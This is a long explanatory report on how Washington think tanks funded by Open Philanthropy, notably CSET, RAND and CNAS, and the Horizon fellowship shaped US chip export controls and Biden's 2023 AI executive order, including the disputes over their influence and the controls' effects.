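# Washington think tanks and US frontier AI policy, 2023 to 2024

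## The think tanks, their main funder and the dispute over paid fellows

Between 2022 and 2024 a small group of research organisations in Washington supplied analysis, draft provisions and staff for the Biden administration's policy on advanced artificial intelligence. The two main parts of that policy were the Commerce Department's restrictions on selling advanced computer chips to China, which began in October 2022, and an executive order directing federal agencies on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and his successor revoked in January 2025. One foundation, Open Philanthropy, funded much of the research and also paid for people to work in Congress and federal agencies. Its critics said that a wealthy donor was steering policy from inside the government. The organisations replied that the government had too few people who understood the technology.

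A frontier model is an AI model at least as capable as the best models of its time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which rule-writers use as a rough measure of the model's power. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Think tanks study public questions and advise policymakers. Most in Washington are nonprofits funded by government contracts, foundation grants and private gifts. Their researchers publish reports and testify at congressional hearings, but they also do some of their work in private. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and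 he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, disclosed the email in Politico. RAND confirmed it and said the draft was not yet final. Researchers also take government jobs. These moves are easy to document, but the records don't show which decisions changed as a result, and much of the dispute over these organisations is about that unknown effect.

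### Five organisations

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in early 2019 to study how new technologies, especially AI, affect national security. By the time it announced an enlarged grant in 2021, it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had earlier run the research agency of the US intelligence services.

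RAND is far older and larger. It began in the 1940s as a research project for the air force and still does much of its work for the Pentagon. Matheny became its president and chief executive in 2022, and under him its researchers began studying catastrophic risks from AI, including the use of AI models to develop biological weapons.

Two other national security think tanks worked on defence and foreign policy before they took up AI. At the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), founded in 2007, Paul Scharre became a prominent advocate of licensing for advanced AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), founded in 1962, covers foreign policy as a whole. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who ran its AI centre, wrote widely read analyses of the chip restrictions.

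The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the newcomer, grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research group in the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and some give priority to catastrophic risk from AI. IAPS staff work largely on compute governance, the oversight of AI through the chips and data centres it needs.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

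Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money for Open Philanthropy, which has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025. The foundation in effect created CSET in January 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years. It gave its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent, and it thought security officials focused too much on technological superiority and too little on accidents and arms races. It also listed the risk that CSET would do harm by drawing regulators' attention to AI too early. That reservation fits badly with the idea that the foundation set up CSET to bring about regulation, though by 2023 several people at organisations it funded were arguing for licences.

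More money followed in 2021. CSET announced an increase of $42 million, and Bordelon gives the same figure, but the foundation's records show $8 million in January and, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, $38.92 million over three years in August. (Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.) Together with the first grant, that comes to about $102 million. Other donors gave CSET much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant of October 2024, for example, was for $275,000.

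Accounts of the gifts to RAND disagree, probably because there were two large ones. Bordelon reported $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* also records the April gift, and reports that Matheny used it to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. The foundation gave another $10.5 million in October 2023. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Matheny divided that money between the training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for the study of China and research for policymakers. Biosecurity is not among the listed uses. A separate biosecurity gift, which Open Philanthropy put at $14 million, appears to be the May gift Bordelon reported, with the amount later revised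 upwards. If so, his total of "more than $15 million" for the year leaves out the October money, and RAND received at least $26 million in 2023. Matheny had discretion over all of it. Open Philanthropy gave another $2.5 million on the same terms in 2024, alongside a separate $5 million.

CNAS received less. Open Philanthropy's October 2020 grant, *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*, was for $116,744, and Bordelon says it went specifically to Scharre. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records a July 2022 grant of $5.15 million over three years for work on AI policy. Good Ventures also lists a later grant of $8.3 million over three years.

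All three organisations told Bordelon that donors do not direct their work. CSET claimed "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, RAND pointed to strict rules against influence by funders, and CNAS replied that it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources. Those assurances address interference after a grant but not the choice of whom to fund, since a foundation can pick researchers who already share its concerns and then leave them alone. The funder did weigh such concerns in Matheny's case, praising him in the 2019 grant record as unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies.

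### From CSET to the White House

The movement of CSET's staff into government was intended. One of the goals Open Philanthropy recorded in 2019 was to prepare staff for key roles in the policy community. Two years later, CSET reported that former employees worked at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

Matheny held senior White House posts on technology and national security from March 2021 to June 2022. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, joined him there and helped shape the chip restrictions. Saif Khan, who had studied semiconductor supply chains at CSET, also moved to the National Security Council. Matheny now heads RAND, which Alstott, another colleague from the Biden White House, also joined. Buchanan has since joined the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies.

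Buchanan entered government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) describes the terms, based on personnel documents the paper obtained through a freedom of information request. Matheny hired Buchanan, Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. If the reimbursement was complete, the government, not CSET's donor, paid for his White House work. Buchanan told the paper that he had strictly followed the law and ethics requirements, and that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the 1970 law to hire AI experts. The Examiner treats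 the arrangement as a possible conflict of interest because Moskovitz had invested in the AI company Anthropic, which later backed chip controls. But it acknowledges that ties to CSET do not show that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had criticized agencies' use of the same law two years earlier. In July 2024 he wrote to the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Transportation, asking whether they were using it to bring in industry-friendly staff to carry out Biden's executive order. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he pointed out that the White House had announced that agencies had finished every required action on time, yet they had hired only 150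 people into AI roles. He concluded that agencies must have relied on borrowed staff, and alleged that large AI companies were pursuing an anti-competitive agenda from within the administration. His letter to the National Science Foundation, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites Bordelon's article, so it is hardly independent confirmation of the article's findings.

The worry had a precedent in technology executives' earlier help in funding dozens of science jobs in the administration through the 1970 law, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee has also posted a draft AI bill with a section on certifications and audits of temporary fellows.

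### The Horizon fellowship

Outside money is a more direct issue for the fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, because the nonprofit funds their salaries. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, helped to launch CSET and hired staff there. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience, and that he had few programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy agreed to try out a fellowship and to house it until he could set up his own organisation.

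Open Philanthropy took fellowship applications until September 2021 and told candidates that congressional fellows' duties would include drafting legislation and educating members on technology. It then spent $2.87 million on the first class, the 2022 fellows. Its published list of that class has 15 names. Two fellows went to the Senate, one to Martin Heinrich's office and the other to a Commerce subcommittee. Three went to federal departments and agencies, and the other ten to think tanks and other nonprofits, including CSET, CSIS, Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties advocacy group.

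Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and took over the programme. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then look for a host, and Horizon pays for one or two years of full-time work. In 2023 the base salary was $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for recent graduates. The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation among Horizon's other donors. Moskovitz and Tuna remained important donors through Good Ventures, which gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

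Bordelon's article of 13 October 2023 made the programme controversial. He counted more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing regime. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

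Four days later, in the Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. "Covertly" is too strong a word for the placements themselves, since Bordelon had found many of them on Horizon's own website. For comparison, Lazzaro reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

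### Objections and replies

The critics Bordelon cited raised different complaints. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that might benefit its backers. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a milder request for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He suspected that Horizon served to mask the link to Open Philanthropy.

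Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also said the foundation had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

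Horizon said it does not pursue policy goals or assign fellows to particular offices. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that it also refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the House Science Committee said its fellow followed the direction of policy staff. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions but would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Nobody in Bordelon's report identifies a provision that a fellow wrote for a funder's benefit. Stretton's rule would apply even without proven misconduct, because it concerns the position a fellow is in.

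Some of Horizon's funding has become harder to trace to its original donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists gifts to Horizon found in tax filings, and the largest for 2024 are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let wealthy donors give without being named in the recipient's public record.

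Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-authored the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried instead about the neglect of harms that AI already causes. Raji listed bias, misinformation, threats to copyright and loss of privacy. Venkatasubramanian called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction" and argued that Congress gives a technology one burst of attention and then moves on. RAND's spokesman disagreed, saying that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects. Levine said the foundation also funded people who did not share its fears of catastrophe, and Zwetsloot mentioned fellows who were auditing AI tools for equity.

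The recruitment wording gives this objection some support. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also welcomed "ideological diversity" and asked for no particular worldview. By October 2023 that language was gone from Horizon's page about the fellowship. The denials may be literally true, since applicants can be interested in these risks without holding a particular belief about them, but a programme that advertises for people with that interest will tend to attract those who think the risks are serious.

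Critics also charged that the network's favoured policies would help the largest AI companies. Raji argued that only some firms could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench them. Levine claimed the reverse, that rules aimed at frontier models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but spare start-ups building less dangerous systems. Such rules would help a start-up with no plans to build a frontier model, because they would bind only its biggest rivals, but a start-up hoping to catch up with OpenAI would eventually have to meet the same requirements with far less money. The companies themselves disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, whereas Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

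Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that Horizon was not the only group placing technical fellows in Congress. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) do so too, and Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows whom the AAAS had placed in Senate offices. This hardly answers Stretton, since his rule would cover company money at least as easily as a foundation's, but it supports Zwetsloot's claim that Congress relies on outsiders for technical staff, which he said he hoped would change.

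By the Washington Examiner's later count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited some. One fellow worked in support of export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable profile written for donors, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship remained in policy or public service. A person close to the institute told the Examiner that some fellows doubt both export controls and effective altruism, and several have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

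## The chip export controls of October 2022 and October 2023

Before they went to work in the Biden White House, CSET's researchers had published a plan to use export controls to stop sales to China of the machines needed to make the most advanced computer chips. Only a few companies can build these machines, and the handful of factories that make the chips depend on them. Export controls require a government licence before listed goods may go to listed countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the lists and decides on the licences.

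### What CSET proposed

Khan and Flynn (2020) reported in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that American, Dutch and Japanese firms held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and Chinese firms about 2 percent. They estimated that if the three governments refused export licences, China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3 percent to 0.2 percent once its imported machines wore out. The estimate assumes that all three governments keep refusing licences and that Chinese firms fail to build substitutes.

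Khan and Flynn took a different view of the chips themselves, wanting democracies to keep selling them to China for peaceful commercial use and to refuse only its military and surveillance agencies. Otherwise, they argued, Chinese customers would turn to Chinese factories and help them grow. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), CSET added specialised materials and software to the goods to withhold, but still favoured broadly permitting commercial chip sales. It also advised against acting alone where other countries could supply the same goods.

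CSET's own evidence then weakened the case for sorting buyers into safe and unsafe. *Silicon Twist*, which CSET published in June 2022, examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state defence companies had released in 2020. It found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. Probably none of the 97 had needed an export licence, and none of the seven sellers was on a US list of restricted buyers. Because the sample is so small, the study is better evidence of how the military bought chips than of how many it had. The military often bought finished systems from universities and private companies, which could import the chips freely.

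CSET concluded that controls on particular end users were probably insufficient and proposed controls based on a chip's technical features. It also warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would alienate partners in the region and endanger the American chip industry.

### The 2022 rule and the A800

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered chips and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The bureau would presume denial for most licence applications, including those for AI chips going to ordinary Chinese companies.

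The equipment controls closely followed Khan and Flynn's proposals, except that Washington acted before the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to join. The chip controls went further than any of the three CSET papers had proposed. They defined chips by technical features, as *Silicon Twist* had suggested, and left weaker ones on sale. But for the most powerful chips, they came close to the embargo that the same study had warned against.

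The 2022 rule covered chips that met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Multiplying by length puts chips on a common scale, since a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. The second was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, which is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

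The A100, from the American chip designer Nvidia, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just over the limit, and the chip's interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia therefore needed a licence to sell it to China. The company responded with the A800, which had the same processing performance but an interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second, so it could sell the new chip there without a licence.

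### The 2023 rule and the H20

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect test. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept 4,800 as a limit on what it now called total processing performance and required a licence for any data-centre chip at or above that figure, including the A800.

The new rule also introduced performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to stop buyers from assembling many small, efficient chips into a system as powerful as one built from restricted chips. A chip with a total performance of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. For a middle tier, exporters had to notify BIS before shipping to China. This tier began at a performance of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density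 of 3.2. (CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls, describes the change as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, but the lower figure applies only in combination with density.)

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, is below all of these thresholds. Its total performance is 2,368, about 1 percent below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold for a chip of that performance.

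| Chip | Processing performance | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No licence |

Neither rule restricted chips based on their memory. CSIS explains that a fast processor sits idle when data reaches it too slowly. The H20 had plenty of fast memory, which made it good at running already trained models. BIS restricted sales of separate high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. The H20 itself did not need an export license until April 2025, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*.

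The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries and, by CSIS's count, 43 more countries through which chips might pass. Chinese companies could still use restricted chips in foreign data centres by renting them through cloud computing services. BIS acknowledged this gap and asked for comments.

### Who shaped the controls

The best account of the decision is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the magazine that the two most influential institutions outside government were CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress had set up the commission as a temporary body, and it recommended chip controls in 2021. By that year, Khan, Buchanan, Matheny and their former CSET colleague Tarun Chhabra were in the administration, as was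 Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the policy.

The group had instructions from the presidential transition onwards to prepare controls on chipmaking equipment. The evidence of influence is strong here, because people who had published a proposal then carried it out. Controls on AI chips came later, as an extension of the plan. Khan helped design them, so he had either changed his mind since 2020 or accepted a broader policy than the one he had published. *Silicon Twist* can't have prompted the decision, because Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, months before CSET released the study.

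The first Trump administration had already done much of the groundwork. It restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and, a year later, used the foreign direct product rule to extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. It also pressed the Dutch to withhold their most advanced chipmaking machines from China. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, describes the policy as "a continuity of action" between the two administrations. Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China generally, but to keep the export controls narrow.

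Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, a much stronger chip than the A100, and officials wanted the October 2022 controls in place before Chinese companies could buy it. In August 2022, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. One former official said that the exercises "clarified" the need to move quickly, though the controls were not a response to them.

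In 2023 the departments argued for months over which chips to restrict. The Commerce Department, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, according to one person familiar with the talks, but three other agencies and the White House refused. BIS is on record as having worked on the new test with its technical advisory committees, through which industry advises it, and it also answered 43 public comments. It attributed its knowledge of loopholes to open-source reporting, public comments and intelligence. The first two could include think tank research, but that is a guess.

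CSIS mostly interpreted the controls after the government had issued them. Its *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published soon after the October 2022 rule, called the controls "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations".

### Making the controls hold

Once the rules existed, researchers at IAPS, CNAS and RAND turned to enforcement. In *AI Chip Smuggling into China* (2023), Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird of IAPS examined smuggling routes and compared six countermeasures. They favoured a registry of who owns each chip, more staff for BIS and stricter checks by exporters. In a CNAS paper the same month, Grunewald and Tim Fist proposed random inspections of chips already sold abroad. If a buyer has secretly resold a tenth of a large stock, an inspector who asks to see 30 randomly chosen chips has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

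Nobody knew how many AI chips smugglers were bringing into China. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated the previous year's total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range was wide partly because the data were poor.

Another proposal was to build the controls into the chips. In the CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers argued that a secure module on each chip could verify facts about its use or location, and that many chips already contained much of the necessary technology. RAND researchers led by Gabriel Kulp worked out two versions the same month. With "offline licensing", a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a digital licence. With a "fixed set", a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of others, so a buyer could not join thousands of them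 into a cluster for training a frontier model. Both depend on security features that can withstand tampering by an owner who has physical possession of the chip and, in China's case, the resources of a state.

CNAS did this work as part of a project on AI safety and stability, which also covered military accidents, weapons testing, and Chinese and Russian thinking about AI. In his contribution, *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Paul Scharre forecast training compute by extending trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. He checked the results against what large companies could afford. He estimated that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, developers could train a model with about 1,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. With better algorithms, that would be equivalent to about a million times GPT-4's compute. The same trends make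 any given capability cheaper every year, so a legal threshold fixed at one amount of compute will cover more and more developers while missing models that reach dangerous abilities with less.

Some of these ideas appeared in rules and bills. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in Biden's last week in office, revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. It set the frontier threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. It also set security conditions for large data centres abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a compromise between controlling AI, promoting American sales and gaining leverage over other governments. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain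 in authorised locations. This requirement resembles the CNAS proposal, but the resemblance doesn't establish who drafted the bill. The bill would require much less of the chips themselves than RAND's two mechanisms would.

### Lost sales, self-sufficiency and smuggling

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours lighter regulation of technology, accepts controls on sales to the Chinese military, but in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) it called losing the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Nvidia's revenue from China, however, almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, even as China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent. The company lost sales it could have made, but demand elsewhere was growing so fast that it still had plenty of money for research.

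Nvidia also says that the controls "enriched Huawei" by giving it customers, a danger Khan and Flynn had described in 2020. Estevez replies that China had set out to replace foreign suppliers in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the controls, and would have done so anyway. Later events give him some support. After the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found no sign that China had relaxed its drive for domestic chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Chinese chip factories were instructed to buy half their tools domestically.

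In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which had used older machines to print each layer in several passes. The controls were supposed to hold China well below that level. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites reports of equipment shortages and low yields of usable chips. American companies' chips accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by late 2025, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Estevez accepts that the controls lose force over time and says they should end once China can make something as good.

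He is less worried about smuggling than the CNAS estimate justifies. He calls it "a little drip here, a little drip there" and says it is too little to supply the volume China needs. If the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips is about right, that is enough for several very large training clusters. He concedes that BIS's roughly 175 enforcement agents can't stop chips made outside the United States from being resold, and he considers rented access to foreign data centres the greater risk. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", although US prosecutors have brought smuggling cases.

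The Chinese military has kept trying to obtain advanced AI chips. Its procurement notices named specific AI chips or computing equipment 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. The notices don't show whether the units received what they requested.

### From the H20 to the H200

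The second Trump administration has kept the licensing system but used it as a bargaining tool. It required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then in August agreed to let Nvidia sell it in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it said it would also approve sales of the H200, which speakers at a CFR briefing the next day called a sea change. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the 2023 measure of total performance, more than three times the limit. Estevez says he would not have allowed it. Khan had objected in 2025 to an even stronger chip that Trump was considering, arguing that Chinese companies could make up for the chip's reduced performance by buying more chips.

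In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule. Estevez says that the rule is still on the books and that the administration is declining to enforce it.

Congress has been moving the other way. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a package of bills to tighten the controls. CSET's McFaul and Bresnick timed *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which presents new evidence from Chinese military procurement documents, to the committee's meeting, much as *Silicon Twist* had preceded the first rule. Another bill, the Match Act, would apply the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. Estevez opposes it because he thinks allies respond better to negotiation. Chatham House, in a comment that Wired-Gov reposted as *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, doubts that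 hardware controls can do much to slow Chinese AI.

According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), the United States still required licences to export its most powerful chips as of July 2026 and had denied them by default for China since 2022, with the H200 as the main exception.

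## RAND, the executive order and the AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration used Executive Order 14110, which the president signed on 30 October 2023, to oversee the American companies building frontier models. Among think tanks, RAND has the best-documented role in writing the order. RAND has confirmed that its researchers contributed, but how much of the text they wrote is disputed.

### From a private proposal to public testimony

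In April 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott privately circulated a licensing proposal meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He told the recipients that it was "not a RAND report". By the autumn, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had publicly recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

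On 19 September Alstott put six recommendations to a Senate homeland security subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). One came close to licensing, though the testimony did not use the word "licence". Independent assessors would examine a frontier model before and during training and again before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. If they found the model insufficiently safe, it "could be held" until the developer fixed the problem. Senator Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

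### RAND's part in the drafting

A few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told RAND staff that the organisation had helped the White House draft it. Politico reported this in December 2023, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated it in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. According to the letter, Politico also found that Alstott and other RAND employees gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4, which covers safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both descriptions could fit the same documents, but neither side has published them.

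Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center for biological and emerging technology risks, complained to VentureBeat that Politico had written in a "conspiratorial tone" about ordinary work. He said that advising policymakers "is literally what we do", and that neither he nor his centre had known about the order or been directly involved in it. Their work might have indirectly influenced other parts of the order, he said, but not its rules on protecting model weights, because AI companies had accepted similar terms in voluntary commitments to the White House months before his team's report on the subject. His point about the commitments is a good one, but his denial covers only his centre, and two of his co-authors on that report were Alstott and Matheny.

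In September 2025 RAND told Fox News Digital that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. In a repost of the story, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, RAND also acknowledged that its researchers had supplied expertise and analysis for the order when policymakers asked. Both statements are consistent with what Matheny told staff if he was describing his employees' work and not his own.

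The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) lists Cruz's five requests, which included a detailed account of RAND's role, every meeting its people had held with federal employees between June and November 2023, and all the research and documents it had given the government since January 2021. He set a deadline of 27 September 2024. There is no public sign that RAND answered.

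The drafts may eventually settle the matter. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request Biden's White House records from January 2030, five years after he left office. A president can keep some categories, including confidential advice, closed for up to 12 years, so the most useful documents could stay closed until 2037.

### Alstott's six recommendations and the order

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) includes four of Alstott's six recommendations in weaker form and omits the core of the other two, contrary to Cruz's claim that it "captures all six."

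| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second; planned rules would make cloud providers report foreign customers' large training runs | Partial |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must protect them from theft | Developers above 10²⁶ must tell the government what protections they have | Partial |
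| Independent assessors review frontier models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of their own safety tests; nobody can hold back a model | Core missing |
| A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | No general safe harbour | Missing |
| Sellers of synthetic genes and gene synthesis machines must check their customers | A federal framework encourages suppliers to screen customers; research funders require grantees to use suppliers that follow it | Partial |
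| Suppliers must screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers screening of sequences; the order sets no length | Partial |

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, but used it only to demand information. A company training a model above the threshold had to describe its plans, its security and who held the weights. It also had to hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The company could then release the model regardless of the results. The Department of Homeland Security was to recommend ways of regulating models that might help someone build weapons, but the order gave it no power to act on its recommendations.

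The order's closest provision to the safe harbour was a programme for recording clinical errors caused by AI in health care. It did not protect frontier developers from lawsuits if they warned competitors about a dangerous flaw.

The best evidence for RAND's influence is the 10²⁶ threshold, which Alstott had proposed in public six weeks earlier for the same class of models. But two groups could arrive at a round power of ten independently, and the order also sets a second threshold, of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, that does not appear in his testimony.

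The order was far more lenient than Alstott on computing clusters. Together, 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly a thirtieth of the order's reporting threshold of 10²⁰. The H100 is about three times as fast, so 10,000 of them reach a tenth of the threshold. An owner would have needed some 100,000 H100s in one data centre before having to report the cluster.

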